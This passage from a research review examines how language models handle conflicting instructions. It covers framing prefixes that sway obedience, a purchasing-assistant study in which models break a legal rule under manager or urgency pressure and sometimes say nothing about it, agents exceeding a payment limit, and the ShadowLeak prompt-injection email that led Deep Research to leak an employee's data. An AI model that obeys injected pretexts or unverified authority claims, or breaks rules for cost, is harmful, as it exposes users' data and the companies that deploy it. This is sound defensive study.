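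The choice of targets limits how widely the percentages apply. Meincke and colleagues deliberately picked substances that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused, because persuasion can change little when a model always refuses or always complies. That was sensible for detecting an effect, but it means the 16-point rise describes borderline requests. An agent that already saves every record anyone asks for would show no rise when someone mentions an audit, even though it would be entirely open to misuse.

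Finally, the models only produced text. A reply could do harm only if a person read it and acted on it, whereas software can carry out an agent's tool call immediately. A model may also describe an action it would not take, or take one it would advise against, so experiments on agents have to count actual tool calls.

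## Whose instruction wins: experiments with conflicting orders

When a model refuses to give a stranger a drug recipe but gives it to a famous scientist, its safety training favors refusal while the wording of the request favors compliance, so it's hard to say why the model complied. Researchers can remove the effect of safety training by giving a model two harmless orders that contradict each other, such as to reply only in English and to reply only in French. The model can't obey both, so its reply shows which order had more influence.

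### Developer against user

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, used this method to test whether models rank a developer's instructions above a user's. They took 100 everyday writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and six pairs of incompatible formatting orders, covering language, capital or lowercase letters, number of words, number of sentences, whether to include certain keywords, and how often to use the word "like". Each order in a pair had priority in turn, giving 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 test cases. In the basic arrangement, the system message contained the priority order, and the user's message contained the task and the competing order. A program checked each reply.

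R1 is the share of replies that obey only the priority order, R2 the share that obey only the competing order, and R3 the share that obey neither. A low R1 can mean that the model chose the wrong order, or that it chose the right one and then miscounted its sentences. Geng and colleagues therefore also calculated a priority adherence ratio (PAR), which leaves out the replies that obeyed neither order:

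PAR = R1 / (R1 + R2)

Suppose a model obeys only the system message's order in 20 replies out of 100, only the user's in 60, and neither in 20. R1 is 20%, and PAR is 20 / (20 + 60) = 25%. When this model obeys just one order, it wrongly picks the user's three times out of four. A model that ignored the ranking and had no other reason to prefer either message would have a PAR of 50%.

When given one order at a time, the six models had success rates from 74.8% to 90.8%. When two orders conflicted, the average R1 ranged from 9.6% for Qwen2.5-7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. Larger models were not reliably better, and GPT-4o, at 40.8%, did worse than GPT-4o mini. A sentence in the system message saying that the model must always follow the order usually helped, but the best result was 63.8%, for GPT-4o on short prompts. All six models date from 2024, so these percentages do not describe current models.

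The content of an order also affected whether it won. When neither order had priority, all six models tended to use lowercase rather than capitals, write more sentences rather than fewer, and leave keywords out rather than include them. An order is therefore more likely to win if it matches what a model already tends to do.

The models seldom mentioned the contradiction, with rates ranging from 0.1% of replies (Qwen2.5-7B) to 20.3% (Llama 3.1 70B). When GPT-4o pointed out a conflict, it obeyed the user's order alone in 0.7% of cases and neither order in about half. Geng and colleagues think this pattern probably comes from OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy.

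In an earlier version of the paper, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) also numbered the two orders and told the model which one to follow if they conflicted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's R1 rose from 20.3% to 76.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 14.2% to 75.8%. These models could follow an explicit ranking, but they did not reliably infer one from the roles of the messages. Stating the ranking in the user's message worked about as well as stating it in the developer's system message, and often better, which is worrying if other people can add text to the context.

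### A CEO against an intern

Geng and colleagues then put both orders in the user's message and attributed them to sources of different status. They set a chief executive against an intern, a peer-reviewed article in *Nature* against a personal blog, and a majority, such as 90% of surveyed experts, against a minority. They tested three of the models, varying which order came first and which one had the higher-status source. The table gives the PAR for each contrast, treating the higher-status source as the one with priority.

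| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | Journal over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every social contrast scored higher than the system message on the same model. Geng and colleagues conclude that models learn social hierarchies from human writing, and that these hierarchies influence the models' behaviour more than the roles developers add later.

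The table supports a narrower conclusion, that only the majority had a clear advantage on all three models. Each order came from the high-status source in half the tests, so a model that ignored the sources would score about 50%. GPT-4o mini scored well above that on all three contrasts, but Qwen2.5-7B barely favoured the CEO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed the intern about twice as often as the CEO, which deference to status can't explain.

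The comparison with the system message is also uneven. The system message's order always came first and apart from the task, while the user's order sat beside the task, which may partly explain why the system message did poorly. No test set a CEO's order against a system message, so the results don't show that the CEO's order would win. And if one message contains orders from both a CEO and an intern, following the CEO breaks no rule and is a sensible guess about what the user wants.

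### Eight words before an order

A later experiment isolates the effect of framing better because only one of the two orders is framed. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 pairs of contradictory but harmless orders. In one pair, for example, one order is to argue that remote work improves productivity and the other is to argue that it reduces productivity. They also wrote 400 prefixes, about 30 for each of 13 strategies, that add social context without changing the task. The prefixes average eight words.

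The team put both orders in one user message, always with the prefix before the second order. They ran every pair in both sequences on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Kimi K2, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next-80B, Mistral Small 24B and Mistral 7B. Another model sorted the replies by which order they satisfied, and its labels matched the researchers' on all 200 replies they checked.

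With no prefix, the models tried to satisfy both orders in 87.2% of cases and followed only the second in 3.8%. With a meaningful prefix, they followed only the second in 46.9%. About half of that rise did not depend on the prefix's meaning, since a few words of nonsense placeholder text in the same position raised the rate to 26.3%. Meaningful prefixes added another 20.6 percentage points on average, from 12.4 for Mistral 7B to 28.0 for Kimi K2.

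The next table shows how often the models followed only the framed order, averaged over the five models.

| Strategy | What the prefix does | Followed only the framed order |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Suggests that the model owes a favour | 63% |
| Status claim | Presents the writer as the model's superior | 62% |
| Direct override | Tells the model to put this order first | 57% |
| Distress and urgency | Describes a crisis or a deadline | 52% |
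| Rapport | Appeals to a good relationship | 52% |
| Fictional role-play | Casts the model as a character | 47% |
| Authority endorsement | Mentions approval from someone important | 45% |
| Guilt | Suggests that refusing would be wrong | 42% |
| Legitimising context | Gives a respectable purpose | 40% |
| Commitment | Appeals to consistency with past help | 39% |
| Virtue | Presents the task as a good deed | 38% |
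| Nonsense text | Nothing (the control) | 26% |
| Social proof | Mentions that others have complied | 26% |
| Hypotheticals | Presents the task as theoretical | 25% |

Of the two appeals to authority, posing as the model's superior produced 62% and mentioning an important person's approval produced 45%. Legitimising context, the strategy closest to a pretext, produced 40%, which is 14 points above nonsense text. That result may understate what a pretext can do, because a false audit notice can be tailored to the recipient's work, while every prefix in the experiment had to suit any task. Geng and colleagues expect that this requirement weakened framings that depend on a specific scenario.

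Social proof did no better than nonsense here, although the majority was the strongest source in *Control Illusion*. The two experiments used "social proof" to mean different things. *Control Illusion* cited large majorities, sometimes of experts, against a minority, while the prefixes here could only mention that others had done as asked. A different set of wordings might also change the ranking, even with 30 per strategy.

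The models largely agreed on the ranking, with a Kendall's W of 0.84 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Models from different companies evidently respond to these 400 sentences in similar ways, which suggests a shared cause.

### Three explanations

One possible explanation is the text that models learn from. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of human writing, in which people mostly obey their superiors, trust experts and return favours. The model may reproduce these patterns. If so, signs of prestige should influence it even when they contain no instruction.

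Another explanation is the later training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions. A model trained this way would treat a statement about whose orders take precedence as another instruction. If so, plainly stating whose orders take precedence should have a large effect, and listing qualifications should have a small one.

The remaining possible explanation is that the model separates sources poorly. Only markers in the context show which source each part comes from. If the model makes little use of them, an order will have much the same influence wherever it appears.

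More than one of these explanations could be true, and the ranking of prefixes gives some support to two of them. Status claims and direct overrides both indicate whose order comes first, so their high scores fit with training to follow instructions. Reciprocity prefixes scored highest even though they don't indicate whose order comes first. Habits learned from human writing explain that result better, since a model doesn't owe anyone a favour.

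In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) looked for when in training deference appears. They had models play pairs of people of unequal rank, such as a principal and a teacher, with one trying to persuade the other. In all six models tested, the higher-ranking character succeeded more often, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points.

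Vijjini and colleagues then compared models that had learned from example answers with related models that had also learned from people's preferences between answers. The advantage of rank hardly changed, rising from 3.4 to 3.8 points for Mistral 7B and from 2.7 to 2.9 for OLMo 32B. They infer that deference comes mainly from pretraining. But even the first model in each pair had some training to follow instructions, so the comparison can't show whether the deference came from pretraining or from that later training. They did not test a model that had only been pretrained, which would be needed to separate the two.

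Two of their other results suggest that deference to rank can change. It was weaker in larger models of the same family, falling from 6.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B to 1.6 in the 70B version. It also shrank when the prompt told GPT-5 to show no such bias, but persuasion then succeeded less than 2% of the time for characters of either rank, down from 16% and 18%. That would be a drawback in an assistant that should change its mind when given good reasons.

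### Credentials and stated precedence

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis (Barkett, 2026), comes closer to separating prestige from instruction. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano each rated how positive a film review was, then saw the other's rating and could revise their own. Barkett counted a copy as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's.

In a pilot, Barkett described the copies' credentials and expertise, much as studies of people do. The lower-status copy deferred only 6 percentage points more often than the higher-status copy, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.23). For the full experiment, Barkett called one copy a senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee, and stated whose judgement took precedence. The junior deferred in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%, a gap of 35 points. Copies described as equals deferred in 44%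 and 43%.

The junior deferred 15 points more often than those equals did, and the senior deferred 18 points less often. Stating the precedence therefore affected the senior's behavior at least as much as the junior's.

Barkett concludes that models treat a doctorate as information about a partner, but treat a stated ranking as an instruction about how much weight to give that partner. This is the best evidence here that training to follow instructions is the main cause, but it comes from one small model. The pilot also can't rule out a modest effect of credentials, and the new prompts changed the job titles as well as adding the statement of precedence.

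Stated precedence also failed when Barkett made the older GPT-3.5 Turbo the senior and GPT-4.1 nano the junior. Both deferred in about three quarters of trials. Barkett suggests that the models can detect to some extent which is more capable, and that a label can't override this. But the two models also deferred equally often when they had no information about status, which is odd if the weaker one can detect that it is weaker. A simpler explanation is that two different models disagree more often than two copies of one model, so both have more opportunities to defer.

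If Barkett is right about the main result, training a model to give less weight to titles would not protect it much. The model complies because it receives an instruction, so it would also need to learn which instructions to disregard.

### Looking inside one model

In *Who is In Charge?*, Siqi Zeng (2025) examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed conflicting instructions like those in *Control Illusion*. The experiments used 120,000 prompts covering the system–user conflict and the three social conflicts.

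Zeng first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to predict whether a reply would obey the priority order, the competing order or neither. Using the activity just before the reply began, the probes scored above 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the predictive information was present by about layer 10 of the model's 32, so the outcome was largely settled before the model generated a word.

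The probes for the three social conflicts relied on similar patterns of activity, but the probes for the system–user conflict relied on a different one. The model may handle formal roles and social standing separately. The difference may also come from the prompts' layout, because only the system–user prompts split the orders between two messages.

Zeng then estimated how far each order pushed the model towards or away from the first word of its reply. The two orders pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of system–user prompts and 16.4% of majority–minority prompts. Zeng takes this opposition as a sign that the model has detected a conflict. Where the orders opposed each other, the majority's order pushed harder in 71.7% of majority–minority prompts, but the system message's order did so in only 10.9% of system–user prompts.

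These results count against the simplest version of weak separation, in which the model can't tell a system message from a user's message. The conflict between system and user messages showed up in the model's internal activity more often than the social conflict did, yet the model usually followed the user. At least in this model, the problem seems to be how much weight the model gives to the source of an instruction.

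Zeng also tried steering, which means changing a model's internal activity as it runs. Zeng added the average difference in activity between the two kinds of conflict, to give the system message some of the majority's influence. In the few examples Zeng tried, this pushed the model towards following instructions regardless of who gave them. In one, the system message allowed the word "like" fewer than two times, the user wanted it at least ten times, and the steered model produced it 339 times. Random changes of the same size sometimes had similar effects, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that a model has a single setting for obedience to authority that developers could redirect to the system message.

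*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) found another sign that models don't apply a ranking consistently. Its prompts gave each instruction a numbered privilege level and stated that lower numbers take priority. Changing the numbers altered the models' behaviour even when the order of priority stayed the same.

### Training and steering models to respect the ranking

If a model detects the source of an order but gives that source too little weight, developers can try to train it to give more. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on artificial conflicts in which the right answer was to follow the higher-ranking instruction. According to Zeng, this made the model better at respecting the ranking and at resisting prompt injection. In a small trial, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on four of their six kinds of formatting conflict and tested it on the other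 two, but the gains were uneven.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares newer methods on the IHEval benchmark. IHEval ranks system messages first, then user messages, earlier conversation and tool outputs, and scores how often a model follows the higher-ranking source. In the table, the training method is HieraCRO, and the steering method is the team's own V-Steer, combined with a prompt that states the ranking.

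| Model | No treatment | Ranking stated in the prompt | Training | Steering and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.8% | 40.7% | 65.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.1% | 25.4% | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% | 14.8% | 41.8% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4% | 14.4% | 46.5% | 47.6% |

Stating the ranking alone made three of the four models slightly worse. Geng and colleagues got good results when they also numbered the individual orders, so the models may have needed help identifying which text the ranking applied to. Training and steering both worked much better, but even in the best result, the model still followed the wrong source in about a third of conflicts.

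The same training can also affect models very differently. On IHEval's safety tasks, a two-stage method called RealGuardrail raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 15.2% to 85.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 11.0% to 61.2% after the first stage, then fell to 20.7% after the second. The second stage improved Qwen's scores on the other tasks, so a developer who checked only an overall score could miss the drop in safety.

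V-Steer needs no training. It adjusts attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier text to the point where the model is generating. It finds the heads where the user's order affects the first word of the reply more than the system message's order does. In those heads, it multiplies the stored signal from the system message's order by 3.5 and the signal from the user's order by 0.25. On the conflicts from *Control Illusion*, this raised obedience to the system message from 4–18% to 70–92%.

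When the method has to treat whole messages as the conflicting text, it also weakens the user's question. Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, then fell from 66.1% to 57.6%. With a gentler setting, the score fell only to 64.2%, and obedience to the system message still rose from 6.8% to 60.6%.

Zeng and colleagues also used V-Steer against social cues, strengthening the intern's order and weakening the CEO's. Before steering, the three models they tested obeyed the higher-status source in 31% to 61% of cases. Steering cut this to between 8% and 23%. They count this as reducing bias, but an unbiased model would show no preference, and at these rates steering may have reversed the preference instead of removing it.

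There is little evidence that either method works on text that arrives through tools, which matters most for an agent. On the benchmark's two tool tasks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.9% and 0% even when the instructions did not conflict, so those tasks can't show whether it learned to rank tool outputs correctly. Steering would probably also make document summaries worse, because an agent has to read a document closely to summarise it, and steering weakens the whole document to suppress one sentence.

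The models in these comparisons are small and date from 2024. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides training data meant for frontier models, the most capable ones. One of its cases uses forged system instructions to try to extract a secret number from the model. A model could learn to resist such forgeries and still accept a pretext.

Hierarchy training has another gap that better data of the same kind may not close. It teaches a model which of two conflicting orders to follow, but the note in the project folder conflicts with nothing, since the agent can both write the summary and save the copy. When Geng and colleagues gave models two contradictory orders without a prefix, the models tried to satisfy both in 87% of cases, and they have even less reason to drop an order when the two are compatible. To resist the note, a model must check whether its writer was entitled to request anything at all,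 and even a perfect ranking of conflicting orders would not prompt that check.

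## The purchasing agent: a legal rule against a manager's exception

A manager can choose a company's suppliers but can't exempt the company from state law. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether language models respect that limit. Twelve models acted as the purchasing assistant of an imaginary company, where an employee asks which of five vendors should supply printer toner. The system prompt tells the assistant to be cost-conscious and includes a note from the legal department about a state environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The regulation concerns ISO 14001, an international certificate for environmental management.

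The cheapest vendor charges $2,800 and has no certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charges $5,200, takes five days longer to deliver and has worse reviews. Okamoto and colleagues counted a reply as compliant if it recommended either of the two certified vendors. When the prompt left out the regulation, no model recommended a certified vendor in more than 8% of trials.

### From "requires" to "not mandatory"

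The legal department's note has three versions. In the imperative version, the regulation requires certified vendors. The informational version mentions a regulation covering purchases from uncertified vendors and adds that the legal department wants staff to know about it. The discretionary version also says that following it is not mandatory. The table shows how often each model complied, usually over 25 trials.

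| Model | Imperative, no fine | Imperative, small fine | Informational, no fine | Informational, small fine | Discretionary, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% | 96% | 68% | 52% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% | 3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% | 25% |
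| MiniMax M2.7 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 64% | 15% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% | 72% | 80% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 19% | 7% |

When the system prompt used the word "requires" and stated no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. One sentence was enough, without a threat, a deadline or a famous name. The regulation was fictional and the models could not look it up, so a false claim in the same place would presumably have worked too. But a model is supposed to trust its system prompt, and the experiment did not test the same sentence in an email or a document.

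The informational wording lowered compliance in eleven models, by 4 to 68 percentage points. This wording never states what the regulation requires, although Okamoto and colleagues describe the three versions as different framings of the same rule. A regulation "covering" certain purchases could be a tax or a reporting duty, so some of the drop may reflect a reasonable reading of a vague note.

This also affects the study's main comparison between models. Across all three wordings and four levels of fine, the models' average compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, but in a third of those conditions the model was told it could use any vendor. With the imperative wording alone, the averages ranged from about 77% to 100%, half the spread.

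A cleaner test changes one verb in the regulation. With no fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied in every trial when the regulation "expects" certified vendors and in 8% of trials when it "recommends" them. *The Deontic Gap* (2026), a paper on the language of obligation, cites an experiment in which wording also affected people. Telling them what they should do changed their compliance more than describing the norm did.

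Okamoto and colleagues advise companies whose models are sensitive to phrasing to write rules as commands. *Imperative Interference* (2026), a study of system prompts in several languages, recommends stating facts instead. These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because a sentence reporting what a regulation requires is grammatically a statement of fact.

### The price of a small fine

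Okamoto and colleagues interpreted their results using three theories of why people obey the law. In deterrence theory, people comply when the penalty they expect exceeds what they would gain by breaking the rule. In legitimacy theory, they comply because they feel the authority is entitled to obedience. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, add that threats of punishment can weaken this feeling.

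The third theory, expressive law, holds that laws also work by coordinating people and giving them information. The legal scholar Richard McAdams gives the example of a one-way traffic sign, which could work without penalties or legitimacy (University of Chicago Law School, *Why Do People Obey the Law?*). Experiments with 7,000 people in three countries support the related claim that laws can change social norms (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023, *Law and Norms*).

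Deterrence alone should not stop the agent from breaking the rule in the toner purchase when the fine is small, because the expected fine is much less than the savings. Choosing the cheapest vendor over the cheapest certified one saves $5,200 − $2,800 = $2,400. The small fine was also $2,400, and the prompt called an audit "unlikely but possible". Okamoto and colleagues treated that phrase as a 20% chance, which gives an expected fine of 0.2 × $2,400 = $480. At a 10% chance, it would be $240.

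The medium fine was $4,800 with a "possible" audit, so the expected fine was about $2,400, which matches the saving. The large fine was $7,200 with a "likely" audit, so the expected fine was about $5,760. The models received the fines and verbal descriptions of the audit's likelihood, but not the probabilities.

With the imperative wording, Gemini 3 Flash complied in 100% of trials with no stated fine, 34% with the small fine, 86% with the medium and 100% with the large. Deterrence explains why compliance rose as the fine grew, but not why it was lower with the small fine than with none stated, since a small fine should deter at least slightly more than no fine.

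*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a similar drop in compliance among people. Six day-care centres in Haifa started fining parents who collected their children late, and late arrivals almost doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. One explanation Gneezy and Rustichini offer is that parents learned from the fine the worst that could happen. The same could apply to Gemini, because "requires" leaves the consequences unstated, while a stated fine appears to define them.

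It's unclear how general this effect is in people. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, surveyed people about the day-care situation and found that fines reduced the lateness they expected of themselves. The effect wasn't universal in models either. Five of the twelve still complied every time under the imperative wording with a small fine. Because the small fine always came with an unlikely audit, the experiment can't separate the effect of the fine's size from that of the low risk of getting caught.

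### The manager and the board

In the next tests, Okamoto and colleagues kept the informational wording and added a note to the system prompt. In one version, a procurement director authorised the assistant to use any vendor and promised to handle compliance questions. In the other, the board made cost the top priority, even at the risk of a fine, as long as the expected fine was less than the extra cost of complying. These are the twelve models' average compliance rates, calculated from the individual results.

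| Stated fine | Regulation only | With the manager's exception | With the board's cost policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 17% | 5% |
| Small | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| Medium | 84% | 42% | 14% |
| Large | 92% | 54% | 29% |

Models differed in how they treated the manager's exception. With a large fine, GPT-OSS-120B still complied with the legal rule every time, while Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 never complied at any level of fine. Qwen 3.5 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 0% when no fine was stated, but was 96% when the fine was large.

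The board policy had the larger effect, and cost-benefit reasoning doesn't explain it well. The expected cost of a $7,200 fine exceeds a $2,400 saving if the chance of an audit is above one in three, and the prompt called an audit likely. The assistant should therefore have chosen a certified vendor under the policy's test, but the models chose one in only 29% of trials. They seem to have followed the policy's general emphasis on saving money and ignored its condition.

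A new employee might also defer to a director who claimed to have reviewed a vaguely worded regulation. These results don't show whether the exception would have worked as well against a rule that said "requires".

### An employee's claim and a standing order

The manager's note and the board policy were in the system prompt, which gave them the developer's authority. Okamoto and colleagues also tried nine kinds of pressure in the employee's own message, which ranks lower. They repeated the tests with a mandate in the system prompt to follow all applicable laws regardless of what the user requested. The table gives averages for four of the nine, again with the informational wording.

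| Employee's message | No mandate, no fine | No mandate, small fine | Mandate, no fine | Mandate, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be a department head approving an exception | 6% | 19% | 68% | 71% |
| Reports a manager's approval | 41% | 37% | 89% | 85% |
| Acknowledges the regulation and overrides it | 43% | 23% | 82% | 78% |
| Says delivery is urgent | 11% | 1% | 45% | 25% |

Okamoto and colleagues call urgency a universal vulnerability because, when the fine was small and there was no mandate, an urgent message reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. But the message also said that both certified vendors would take too long, which ruled out every compliant choice. It therefore changed the request as well as its framing.

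A model could have referred the conflict to the legal department, but the compliance rates leave out replies that named no vendor. These replies made up 0.2% to 12.7% of trials, depending on the model. Okamoto and colleagues argue that the published rates are therefore upper bounds, since a model that names no vendor has not complied. It hasn't broken the rule either, and asking may be the best response when the rule and the deadline can't both be met.

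When there was no stated fine, the department head's claim did even more damage than urgency. Any employee could have typed that claim, and the assistant had no way to check it.

Claims of authority sometimes made a model more likely to follow the regulation. When the fine was small, Gemini 3 Flash followed it in about 10% of trials without pressure, but in 60% when the employee reported a manager's approval or overrode the regulation. The model may have recognised an attempt to get round the rule, much as Meincke and Shapiro described models rebelling against a sales pitch. Or the messages may have drawn attention to a requirement that the legal department's note had left vague.

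News of a penalty elsewhere also restored compliance. When the employee mentioned that another office had just been fined for a similar order, compliance with a small fine rose from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. Deterrence and expressive law could both explain this, since the news makes an audit seem more likely and also suggests that people are expected to follow the rule.

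The mandate helped some models much more than others. Averaged over the nine kinds of pressure with no fine or a small one, it raised compliance by 76 points for Grok 4.1 Fast but only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash. Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time under all nine. The mandate also helped when the employee reported a manager's order to buy the cheapest after GPT-OSS-120B had already recommended a certified vendor. The model kept its recommendation 14% of the time without the mandate and 92% with it.

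Instructions of this kind have less effect in harder tests. In *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, the Aithos Foundation (2026) gave agents the text of the relevant EU law, an order to follow it and examples of breaches. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%. In these scenarios the company deploying the agent also ordered the illegal act, so the agent had to choose between two conflicting instructions from the same source.

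### What a reviewer would see

Okamoto and colleagues had another model classify 6,743 replies that recommended an uncertified vendor. In 96% of them, the visible explanation mentioned the regulation or its enforcement. Most of these replies acknowledged a conflict but still recommended the cheap vendor. Reminding the models that the rule exists would therefore not be enough to prevent these recommendations.

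This openness is useful to a reviewer, but limited. Compliant replies can also mention the regulation, so the reviewer still has to check the chosen vendor against the rule. For a yes-or-no matter like certification, software could do that without reading the explanation. If a reply cites the director's approval, the reviewer would also have to ask the director to confirm it, because the reply only repeats an unverified claim.

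The 96% figure also depends on the mix of tests. In the basic trials without added pressure, each model failed to mention the rule in between 7% and 27% of its violations. Under employee pressure without a mandate, the range was 0% to 5%, perhaps because many of the employees' messages mentioned the rule. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash were among the most compliant models but had the highest overall rates of these silent violations.

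A vague query from a reviewer often doesn't change a model's choice. When the fine was small, asking a model to double-check an uncertified choice led it to switch in 0% to 62% of cases, and four of the ten models tested never switched. Telling it that the regulation required a certified vendor led it to switch in 67% to 100% of cases, but a reviewer has to know the rule to do that.

### One order for toner

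All the main results come from a single toner purchase. Replacing the toner with other office supplies or safety equipment made little difference in the four models that Okamoto and colleagues checked, but every version used the same vendors and prices. Privacy or employment rules might produce different results. Each kind of pressure also had only one wording, and with 25 trials, a single result has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way.

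Ten of the twelve models are open-weight, and the other two, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were not their developers' most capable models. Developers' descriptions of how they trained the models did not predict which ones would comply. Okamoto and colleagues sorted the models into safety-trained and task-optimised groups in an earlier draft but dropped the grouping in the August 2026 version.

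Also, the assistant only recommended a vendor, and an employee would still have had to place the order. *EAIR* (2026) tested agents that could make payments themselves, under a $40 quarterly limit on compensation to customers. The agents exceeded the limit in 48 of 60 runs. In 47 of those, the overspending came from payments by several agents, and the rules for single payments allowed each one.

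## The email that cited a compliance system

The toner assistant could only recommend a purchase, but many agents can act on what they read. One is ChatGPT's Deep Research, which spends up to half an hour searching the web and a user's connected accounts before it writes a report. In 2025, security researchers got it to send an employee's name and address to an outside server by emailing its user about routine personnel work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses the email as its main example.

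Zvika Babo, Gabi Nakibly and Maor Uziel of the security company Radware found the flaw and describe it in *ShadowLeak*. They reported it to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling them, and acknowledged it on 3 September.

### How the attack worked

The demonstration required two emails in the user's inbox. One was a genuine personnel message containing an employee's details. The other, from the attacker, looked like a follow-up to a reorganisation and listed a few ordinary office tasks. The user then asked Deep Research to read the day's emails and check every source about a new employee process. The agent read both messages, put the employee's details into a web address and opened it. The address led to a server the attacker controlled, so the attacker could read the details in its log. The user saw no sign of this, and an employer's network monitoring would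 have missed it because the request came from OpenAI's computers.

The researchers combined several social engineering techniques in the email. Their pretext was that a compliance system had to check the employee's record. They claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to submit the details, warned that the user's report would be deficient without this step, and gave false assurances that the data was public and the destination secure.

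The email needed more than its pretext to work. Earlier versions failed, including one that claimed the user had asked for the transfer. The final version also contained technical directions that got past some of OpenAI's software checks. Radware found it relatively easy to convince the model that the task was legitimate, but harder to get the agent to carry out a suspicious request. The attack's success rate therefore doesn't measure the effect of the pretext.

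The success rate is also uncertain. OpenAI gives 50% for the user request described above, while Radware reports 100% in repeated tests of its final method. Neither gives the number of trials, and they may have tested different versions of the email or the agent.

The case shows that a claimed compliance duty can form part of a successful attack on a widely used product. Because the harm was disclosure rather than a file write, the case doesn't show that the same claim would get an agent to save an unwanted record.

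### Detecting a lie

Companies often try to stop injections with a filter that checks incoming text for malicious content before the agent reads it. OpenAI says such filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind. Early injections contained obvious commands to ignore other instructions, which a filter can learn to recognise. Rejecting a false claim of authorisation is closer to "detecting a lie", and the filter often lacks the context to do that. The text of an email can't show whether a company has a compliance system or whether anyone authorised the assistant to use it.

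This email did have other suspicious features, such as the technical directions, so a good filter might have caught it. Radware recommends removing hidden text from emails, because an attacker can make instructions invisible to the user, but that would not help against a visible false claim. Radware, which sells products for protecting agents, prefers to monitor whether an agent's actions still fit the user's goal.

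OpenAI concludes that developers should limit what a deceived agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps refunds regardless of what the worker believes.

### Sources, sinks and Safe Url

OpenAI decides where to put such limits using source–sink analysis, an established method in software security. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the Radware case, the source was the email and the sink was the agent's ability to open any web address. In the project folder, the source is the colleague's note and the sink is the write operation.

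OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how Safe Url, the company's check against data leaks through web addresses, works. A web address can contain data as well as a destination, and websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. A list of trusted sites would not prevent leaks, since a trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms.

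OpenAI instead compares the exact address with an index of public web addresses. A separate program builds the index by scanning the public web and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. An address in the index is unlikely to contain a user's private data, so the agent can open it automatically. An address newly built from an employee's personal details should not be in the index. If an address is missing from the index, the software either prompts the agent to try another way or shows the user a warning and waits for approval.

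This check doesn't depend on whether the email was honest, so a more convincing email would not get past it. But the check covers only one sink, and OpenAI notes that it doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or stop a site from deceiving the user. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who reported a similar leak to OpenAI in 2023, calls the check a significant improvement. He warns that small amounts of information can still leak and that OpenAI's developers may not apply the check everywhere.

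Radware also found a later vulnerability, ZombieAgent, that let attackers steal data through ChatGPT's memory and connected accounts. OpenAI patched it in December 2025, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026). A check on web addresses would not stop an agent from saving an extra copy in a second folder. Preventing that requires a limit on file writes.

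### The same words, true or false

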